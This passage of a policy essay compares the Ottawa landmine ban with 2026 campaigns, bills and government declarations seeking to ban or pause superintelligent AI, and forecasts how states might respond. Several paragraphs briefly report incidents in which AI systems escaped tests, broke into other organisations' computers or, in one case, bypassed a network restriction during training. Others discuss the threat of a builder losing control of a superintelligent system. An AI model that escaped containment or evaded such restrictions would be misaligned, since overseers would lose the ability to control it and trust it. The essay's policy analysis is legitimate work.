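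The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 and 24 September 2026, combines a ban on superintelligence with a pause on advanced AI work already under way. The House version, described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to oversee the industry. Until the department had staff and safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, or deploy an unreleased one. Companies could apparently keep running models they had already released. Superintelligence would stay illegal after the pause ended, and people who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

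Others want development to continue more slowly. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Using AI to build better AI is known as recursive self-improvement. Anthony Aguirre, who runs FLI, wrote in *Statement* (2026) that governments should halt it altogether, license AI companies, and make their executives criminally liable for significant harm.

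The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched in September 2025, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. Such red lines do not necessarily limit how capable AI becomes. The European Union's AI Act already bans some uses, such as social scoring, but a company can obey those bans and still build a more capable model every year.

Most of these campaigners would not restrict narrower tools. Aguirre says that developers can build controllable AI that helps to make scientific discoveries and cure diseases. But it is hard to say where such tools end. The Mine Ban Treaty defines a mine by what sets it off, which anyone can check. The House bill defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions that could destroy or disempower humanity. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders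 claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities had become unacceptable.

The bill therefore bases its pause on training computation, which is easier to measure. It generally treats a system as advanced if training it took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that the head of the new department would adjust every year. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, above that threshold. The pause would therefore cover most of the leading models of the past three years, including many that nobody considers superintelligent.

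### Open letters

FLI said it aimed to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. This resembles the start of a cascade as Sunstein described it, in which people speak out once they learn that others share their view. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted more than 50,000 signatories soon after the launch, including five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders, and political figures from left and right. The range of names is more significant than the total, since members of the public can sign.

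The red lines campaign has fewer but more carefully chosen supporters. Its launch release lists more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations, and the individuals include nine former heads of state or ministers. The Global Call for AI Red Lines cites agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents. These precedents are only partly encouraging, since the biological weapons treaty has no inspectorate and the UN's 2005 declaration on cloning isn't binding. Less than a month before the campaign's deadline, governments had not agreed on any set of red lines.

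In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause, and summarizes its argument as saying that no company or country can slow progress alone.

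Like the retired generals whom the landmine campaign recruited, these employees are hard to dismiss as ignorant of the technology. Signing is riskier for them than it was for the generals because they are still in their jobs. But the letter probably attracted so many of them partly because its request was modest, so it is weak evidence of how many would support an actual pause.

### ControlAI's private briefings

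ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, focuses on persuading legislators. In late 2024 it began writing to British parliamentarians who had never heard of it, offering to brief them individually on the risk that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. It then asked them to publicly support binding regulation. It plans to do the same with institutions in other countries, and it gives citizens anywhere simple tools for contacting their politicians.

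ControlAI had reported 125 signatories from several parties by 5 May 2026, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum. That is fewer than one in ten members of the two houses, but a lot for a small group that started with cold emails. Elsewhere, ControlAI says it has briefed over 150 parliamentarians and has more than 100 supporters. If most of the supporters came from those briefings, ControlAI persuaded a majority of the parliamentarians it briefed, though those who agreed to attend were presumably more open to the idea than their colleagues.

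ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which its supporters signed, is fairly mild. It states that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI, but it doesn't mention a ban. ControlAI displays its supporters' names and faces, much as the ICBL gave journalists a list of the governments on its side.

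ControlAI then raised its demand by drafting the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the House of Commons. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, and his government replied that a ban was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The drop from 125 names to just over 70 may mean that some supporters of regulation don't want a ban, but ControlAI also had much longer to collect the first set. The bill is a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

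The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, has instead drafted a possible treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power used to train AI, track the specialised chips and forbid research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI. The draft starts with the two states whose agreement matters most, whereas the Ottawa process went ahead without the great powers. MIRI concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

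### What the incidents changed

FLI, the red lines campaign and ControlAI began before the incidents of 2026, in which AI systems escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' computers. The bills and most of the government declarations came afterwards. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) links the bills to growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026), who leads ControlAI, cites the incidents to argue that governments should act before "another warning shot". The incidents clearly drew attention to the issue, but every government learned of them at about the same time, so the burst of declarations that followed is weak evidence that governments were imitating one another.

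### Public opinion

FLI also commissioned a poll of American adults. According to *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, 64 per cent agreed with the position in the 2025 statement and 5 per cent supported the status quo.

FLI's 64 per cent combines people who want developers to wait until superhuman AI is proven safe and controllable with people who never want anyone to build it. FLI also described the status quo as fast, unregulated development, and few people would choose an option described that way. The result shows that Americans want caution, but not how many would accept a pause that stopped American companies while others caught up. In its 1996 poll on mines, Gallup asked a more practical question, whether the respondent's own country should sign a ban.

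### What the companies endorsed and what they paused

The heads of some AI companies now say openly that development may have to slow down. At the end of July 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI said he had discussed the "need" for a slowdown, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would be better off if all held back, but each has a reason to go on whatever the others do.

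On 30 November Amodei published an outline for legislation. It would require companies to assess risks before they train or internally deploy advanced models, require independent tests and let the government block unsafe models, and give outside evaluators the same access as employees. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Casar answered that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

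Both companies have also stopped some of their own work. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training bypassed a network restriction, OpenAI said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks and, by Amodei's account, later delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

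These pauses were real sacrifices for companies in a race. They also show that a developer can stop training when it wants to, which some people had doubted. But each company stopped to repair its security or safeguards, chose when to do so, and kept the right to decide when to start again. None promised to stay below any level of capability.

### Counting governments

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories represented 20 countries and the European Commission, since two were Finnish and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. Aguirre wrote that 22 countries had adopted the appeal, which is two too many. Five of the 20 countries had belonged to the ten-country core group that prepared the mine ban: Canada, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway and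 South Africa.

In 1997 those five wanted to abolish a weapon, but this time they asked companies for compulsory testing before deployment, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. They did not propose a capability level at which development should stop. The appeal is not binding, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* explains, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories.

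France organised an appeal of its own on 9 November. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens with a shared interest in "building advanced artificial intelligence that is safe, secure, useful, and widely available". Seven companies signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. They promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to shut down their models, but the French communiqué set no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI*. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacks means of enforcement, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

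The United States rejects international control of AI. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for AI, and added, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licences for releasing new models. A week after the speech, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord cannot be enforced in court, and the Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves.

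In late September, Washington and Beijing also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue. If they ever negotiate a limit on AI, they might do it in that dialogue, but they have not agreed to one so far.

| Government | What it has accepted | What it has refused or left out |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A voluntary accord with six companies; a dialogue with China | International control; compulsory licences before release |
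| China | The dialogue with the United States | Not among the first signatories of the Finnish–Norwegian appeal |
| Britain | Cooperation on testing and standards | A ban on superintelligence |
| France | The Paris Call | Any retreat from the race: President Macron says France will take part |
| Finland, Norway and 18 others | The September appeal | Any ceiling on capability in the text they signed |

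Several of these governments are helping to build the technology they want to control. British and Norwegian ministers agreed on 12 November to explore sharing methods for testing advanced AI. According to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, they also planned to look at joint work on computing infrastructure and on AI for defence. A government can support both AI testing and AI development without contradicting itself, whereas governments that want to keep landmines don't usually lead the campaign against them.

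The European Union has gone furthest in binding law. Its AI Act bans certain uses and requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it sets no limit on how capable a model may be. In the US Congress, both versions of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act went to committee. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, and Sanders plans to reintroduce his when the next Congress meets in January 2027.

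The American government has already shown that it can temporarily restrict access to AI models. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Those measures controlled who could use the models, but the companies could still develop successors.

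## What each explanation predicts for AI restraint

No national government has accepted a limit on how capable AI may become, so AI restraint has no adoption record yet. The explanations of the mine ban can still yield forecasts, but these are only inferences, because Finnemore and Sikkink, Price and the realists were theorizing about other subjects and did not predict how governments would treat AI.

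### Half a mine ban and half an AI ban

A forecast has to cover both how many states would join a ban and what the ban would achieve, because a ban that only some states join works much worse for superintelligence than for mines.

If half of the world's states ban mines, people in those states are safer because their own armies lay no new mines and deminers clear the old ones. Croatia finished clearing its minefields even though Russia never joined the mine ban treaty. Each state that joins protects more people, whatever the remaining states do.

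If half of the world's states banned superintelligence but one state that could build it stayed out, the ban might change only who builds the system and when. If campaigners are right that such a system could kill or disempower everyone, people in the member states would be in as much danger as anyone else. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains MIRI's draft treaty, estimates that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. These are rough estimates of how long others would take to reach today's frontier, and superintelligence might still be some way beyond it.

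A partial ban could even make matters worse. MIRI warns that the most cautious developers would slow down while the most reckless went ahead, and that a single reckless project could cancel out the benefit of everyone else's restraint.

The contrast with mines applies only to dangers that cross borders. A country that bans social scoring by AI protects its own residents even if its neighbours allow it, so such bans could be useful even if states adopted them one at a time. A limit on AI capability could be useful in the same way only if the states outside it could not build more capable systems.

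### The cascade forecast

The cascade account assumes that governments care about their standing among other states, and that the pressure to join a ban grows as more states join. If so, a treaty against superintelligence could gain members quickly. Most governments have no AI company near the frontier, so they would give up little by joining, and the first to join could also gain prestige.

But a third of the world's states, about 65, could join without slowing the leading developers. By Finnemore and Sikkink's definition, the critical states here are those that can build the most advanced systems, chiefly the United States and China, and those that control the supply of chips. According to MIRI, a few companies dominate that supply. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that etch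 the smallest circuits. Two South Korean companies and one American company dominate the market for the memory these chips use.

The cascade account is easier to test for AI than for landmines, because scholars can name the critical states in advance. With mines, they could identify those states only after seeing who followed whom. But success is harder with AI. A cascade needs only some of the critical states, while a limit on AI needs every state that could exceed it to join, or some way of stopping those that refuse.

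The number of countries that join an AI agreement may also matter less than whether the United States or China joins. Greece waited for Turkey before ratifying the mine ban, and the United States and China may likewise be waiting for each other. If so, a hundred other members would put little pressure on either.

Imitation can also make governments want a technology. Finnemore and Sikkink cite an argument by Dana Eyre and Mark Suchman that developing countries may acquire high-tech weapons for status, regardless of how useful they are in war. Governments could want advanced AI for the same reason. Finnemore and Sikkink also report a claim by John Boli and George Thomas that norms spread better when they rest on principles central to world culture, one of which is "rational progress". Halting a technology is harder to present as progress than women's suffrage was.

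Reluctance to join an AI agreement can spread too. MIRI expects companies in countries that might join to lobby against joining, because they would have to compete with less careful companies in countries outside the agreement. The cascade explanation therefore predicts that many countries would join with little effect on AI development, unless the United States and China act early or together.

### The advocacy forecast

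The advocacy account assumes that campaigners can change what governments believe and make a policy embarrassing to keep. Several features of mines made both easier. The table's comparison with AI is an inference, except where the text below names a source.

| What helped the mine campaign | Mines | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Amputees in hospitals and at conferences | Some victims of present systems, none of superintelligence |
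| A short causal chain | Somebody steps on a mine and it explodes | Data, software, operators and commanders can all contribute |
| A clear object to ban | A device that its victim sets off | A level of ability, or an amount of computation that stands in for it |
| An existing stigma to graft from | Chemical weapons and the laws of war | Biological weapons and human cloning, though people also use AI every day |

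The closest published comparison is Kamnerdrat's *From Landmines to Algorithms* (2026), an essay on the Thai foreign ministry's website. It compares the Ottawa process with the campaign against autonomous weapons and gives three reasons why the later campaign has achieved less. First, most of the harm has not happened yet, so opponents can call the campaigners alarmist. Second, the campaign has not won over any permanent member of the UN Security Council, whereas France and Britain broke with the United States over mines. Third, its members disagree about which argument to make. Academics and robotics experts wanted to discuss arms races and global security, but the larger organisations insisted on talking about protecting civilians.

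The first reason applies even more strongly to superintelligence, which nobody has built. Williams (1999), in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, called the mine treaty the first comprehensive prohibition of a conventional weapon in widespread use. The campaign had so many victims to show because the ban came after mines were already widely used. Governments banned blinding lasers before there were victims, but they gave up little.

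Kamnerdrat's third reason is harder to judge, since a campaign may start to quarrel because it is making no progress. But advocates of AI restraint are also divided. Some want a ban, some a pause and some only a slowdown, whereas the ICBL made one demand from the start.

AI has already been involved in harm to civilians. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera et al., 2026) opens with the American missile that destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. Citing a Military Times investigation, the paper reports that the likely cause was outdated data in the Pentagon's AI targeting platform, which still classified the school as a military site. These victims are as visible as any mine victim, but the causal chain is much longer. A defence ministry can blame the data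 or the officers who relied on it, and argue that a better system would have caught the mistake.

Other cases have produced local campaigns. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after facial recognition software misidentified him, and activists took up his case. But such protests have stayed scattered and have addressed particular harms, according to Waging Nonviolence (2025). The 2026 incidents, in which AI agents broke out of tests, are closer to what campaigners fear. The causal chain was short, but the damage was to computers and is hard to convey in a photograph.

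Campaigners for AI restraint do have one advantage over the ICBL, because superintelligence would threaten voters in rich countries and their leaders. Those voters were unlikely ever to step on a mine, so the ICBL had to make them care about strangers.

On balance, the advocacy account predicts that campaigners will keep AI on the agenda, win declarations and perhaps get a treaty among countries that have no leading AI companies. To change US or Chinese policy, they would have to convince officials there that AI endangers the country that builds it.

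### The state-interest forecast

According to the state-interest account, governments restrain themselves when they give up little by doing so, as most did when they banned landmines. Governments with leading AI companies expect to gain a great deal from AI, so if this account is right, they will refuse to accept a ceiling on it.

Forethought describes an extreme scenario in which superintelligence lets the United States produce 99 per cent of the world's GDP. A government that gives this even a small chance of happening will hesitate to let a rival get there first. The Washington think tanks and magazines that oppose a pause usually worry about nearer dangers. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools while under constant attack, and that Washington cannot offer the guarantees a treaty like the Non-Proliferation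 Treaty would need.

AI development may also have no natural stopping point. *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that hardly anybody wants a nuclear weapon big enough to make the whole Earth uninhabitable, but that no level of AI intelligence is obviously enough.

The forecast changes if leaders believe that the system would endanger its own builder. Mines killed soldiers on the side that laid them, but no minefield threatened the survival of the state that owned it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would. The case for racing assumes a system strong enough to defeat a great power's armed forces, and that same strength makes the race dangerous. If the builder lost control of the system, it could defeat the builder too. A rival that believed in its power might attack the data centres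 before the system was finished. Even if the builder kept control, whoever commanded the system might escape every democratic check at home.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the AI race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, each side prefers that both hold back, and races only if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing while the other holds back. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* reaches the same conclusion with a table of payoffs. It raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the grounds that cooperation would reduce several risks at once, which makes mutual restraint each side's preferred outcome. The conclusion depends on governments ranking mutual restraint above racing alone, and a government could reject that ranking.

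*Are we Doomed to an AI Race? (2026)* models how costly a loss of control would have to be before the leading country and its rival would each pause, provided the other did. It assumes a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A simpler calculation, which is not from that paper, shows why this risk matters so much. Suppose the rival has already paused. A government thinks that building superintelligence alone would bring a gain *G*, but with probability *r* would bring a loss *L* instead. It should pause if

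*rL* > (1 − *r*)*G*.

If *r* is 15 per cent, the loss has to be about six times as large as the gain, and if *r* is 5 per cent, more than 19 times as large. A leader who expects a catastrophe to destroy the country may easily believe the loss is large enough in either case, but one who imagines an expensive accident won't. Pausing also doesn't remove the danger if the rival is still racing, because the rival may cause the catastrophe.

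Campaigners often write as if governments already believed that superintelligence is a threat. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, says that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that leaders who expect themselves and their children to die will sincerely keep a treaty. That is plausible, but AI scientists disagree about how close superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be. Campaigners therefore still have to convince governments that a technology that looks immensely valuable is a threat, whereas mine campaigners had to convince defence ministries that a weapon was less useful than they had assumed.

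MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) suggests that rivals can cooperate once they see such a threat. It compares a halt to wartime cooperation, such as Britain's alliance with the Soviet Union against Germany and the truce between Chinese Nationalists and Communists to fight Japan. MIRI prefers this comparison to nuclear non-proliferation because non-proliferation aims to keep a weapon from spreading, while a halt would also stop the superpowers' own AI development. It concedes that critics could call the threat from AI unclear, not really external, or impossible to defeat. These are serious weaknesses. German troops were already inside the Soviet Union when Churchill offered his support, so nobody had to be persuaded that the threat was real.

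Nuclear history suggests that fear leads to limits more easily than to abolition. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at one in three or higher. Finke argues that such beliefs made governments accept international inspections they would otherwise have found too intrusive. But the superpowers kept their weapons, and the inspections applied mainly to states without nuclear weapons.

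### Could states that can't build superintelligence stop those that can?

Members may have several ways to affect non-member states, though the partial-coverage argument assumes they have none. They could withhold chips, close their markets, make AI development look illegitimate, and draft a treaty that those building AI might later want.

Chips give suppliers the most power over AI, because a country without a steady supply of advanced chips would find it very hard to train the largest models. MIRI adds that chips wear out and become obsolete, so a country that lost its supply would gradually fall behind. No group of suppliers could have stopped the landmine trade, because almost any country could make or buy simple mines.

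MIRI's plan depends on the United States and China joining. Without them, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have to refuse chips or machinery to American companies, which design most of the chips. Taiwan and South Korea also rely on American military support. Forethought instead advises these countries to help the United States win the race against China and to bargain over their share of the benefits. So a chip embargo by states that can't build superintelligence is more plausible against a third country than against the United States or China.

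Closing markets would have a weaker effect. MIRI proposes that members of an AI agreement ban imports of AI services from countries outside it. Losing customers nearly ended mine exports by countries that stayed out of the mine ban, but it did not end production for their own armies. Losing foreign customers would hurt AI companies more than it hurt mine manufacturers, but a government that wanted superintelligence for military reasons could still pay for it.

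On legitimacy, Wan and colleagues are hopeful about a treaty on autonomous weapons without the great powers. They recommend copying the process that banned cluster munitions. Governments would agree on the goal before negotiating, set a deadline, allow votes and include civil society. They expect the great powers to stay out at first and the standard to spread later. The cluster munitions ban supports only the first half of that expectation, since its members kept their promises but the main users kept using the weapons. The advice also doesn't transfer directly to superintelligence, because it concerns battlefield weapons, where a partial ban still limits what its members do in war.

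The most realistic benefit is preparation. After a serious accident, governments might want an agreement within weeks, and would need definitions, inspectors and a text. Austria's early draft of the landmine treaty saved time this way in 1996. Scher and colleagues want measures ready before leaders decide to act, and propose building the agreement in stages. States without leading AI companies could start by tracking chips and testing definitions among themselves, but this would be useful only if the states with those companies later wanted to join.

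If they didn't, members could try coercion. MIRI cites the sanctions on North Korea and the repeated sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as examples of how states deal with countries that pursue dangerous technology. But North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, and by MIRI's reasoning, one such failure with superintelligence could be catastrophic.

### Verification and exit

A secret superintelligence project would be a far greater danger to other countries than a secret store of mines, so the United States and China would both want proof that the other had stopped.

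The record of verification is discouraging. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s but none in the 2000s. Outside the nuclear field, only two major agreements since the Second World War have had verification requirements, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). One covers chemical weapons, and the other, which covers conventional forces in Europe, has collapsed.

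This is one reason many researchers use nuclear treaties as their model for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research (2025)* reviews that work and finds that where formal verification looks too difficult, researchers turn to other Cold War lessons, such as transparency, confidence-building and contacts between experts.

The LessWrong sceptic and Scher and colleagues disagree about whether anyone could verify a halt to AI. The sceptic points out that training an AI model is much easier to hide than a nuclear test, which is nearly impossible to conceal. Scher and colleagues reply that frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors could find and watch. Their draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It also requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which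 together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept at a monitored site. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)*, a research agenda, raises the possibility that tracking all AI chips early could make a secret data centre much less likely.

Chips are the best thing to count, but counting them won't be enough for long. Finke points out that better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, so capability can keep rising under a fixed limit on computation. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some research, which is much harder to inspect than a data center.

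The rules for leaving would be difficult to set too, because an easy exit makes governments more willing to join but also makes it easier for them to resume the race when they are most tempted to. The five governments that left the mine ban had to give six months' notice. Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long and members would want time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. MIRI would make leaving much harder by requiring a departing state to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large groups of chips, and the other members could still act against it afterwards.

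The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* recommends starting with restraints that need no trust. One is a rule against letting military AI escalate a conflict without human authorisation, since an army that breaks it endangers itself first. Another is a direct line between rivals for emergencies. The state-interest account predicts that governments will accept such measures easily, because each government wants them whatever others do. By the same reasoning, a government's acceptance of these measures is weak evidence of whether it would accept a ceiling on capability.

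### Would leaving other AI tools free make a ban easier to accept?

Most proposals for AI restraint would let people keep using narrower tools. This should make a ban easier to accept, as it did with blinding lasers. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using today's AI models, and MIRI would offer members access to shared computing clusters as a reward for joining.

But the exemption covers AI that governments already have, while the race is to develop future systems. It also excludes some modest new models. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times as much computation as their limit allows. People could keep using it, but nobody could train another model on that scale. They accept that their agreement would give up some benefits of AI and impose costs on industry.

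Exemptions also make cheating easier for AI. An army that has given up anti-personnel mines can keep anti-vehicle mines because an inspector can tell the two apart, but the same chips can run a permitted medical tool and train a forbidden model. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to be separate from the rest of the economy. That would be true of a secret military programme, but it describes the present industry poorly, because the companies closest to the frontier train general-purpose models and sell them to the public.

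### What would count for or against each forecast

| Account | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | The United States, China or a chip supplier accepts a limit soon after its peers do, without new evidence of danger | More than a third of states ban superintelligence, and the builders and suppliers carry on as before |
| Advocacy | Governments facing a strong campaign act before similar governments without one | Governments act only after accidents, at the same pace with or without a campaign |
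| State interest | Builders refuse a ceiling until their own officials treat loss of control as a threat to the state | A builder accepts a binding ceiling while it still expects a large advantage and doesn't fear its own systems |

Some events would fit more than one account. If the United States and China agreed on a limit after a serious accident, their new fear could explain the agreement under the state-interest account, while campaigners could say they had prepared officials to see the accident as a warning. Internal records from before the accident would help distinguish these explanations. If they showed that officials were already using the campaigners' arguments, the campaign probably mattered.

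The terms of an agreement would also help show why governments signed it. Allowing inspectors into American and Chinese data centres would be a much bigger sacrifice for both governments than signing a declaration. If both let them in, they would probably have come to fear an uncontrolled race more than giving up the lead.
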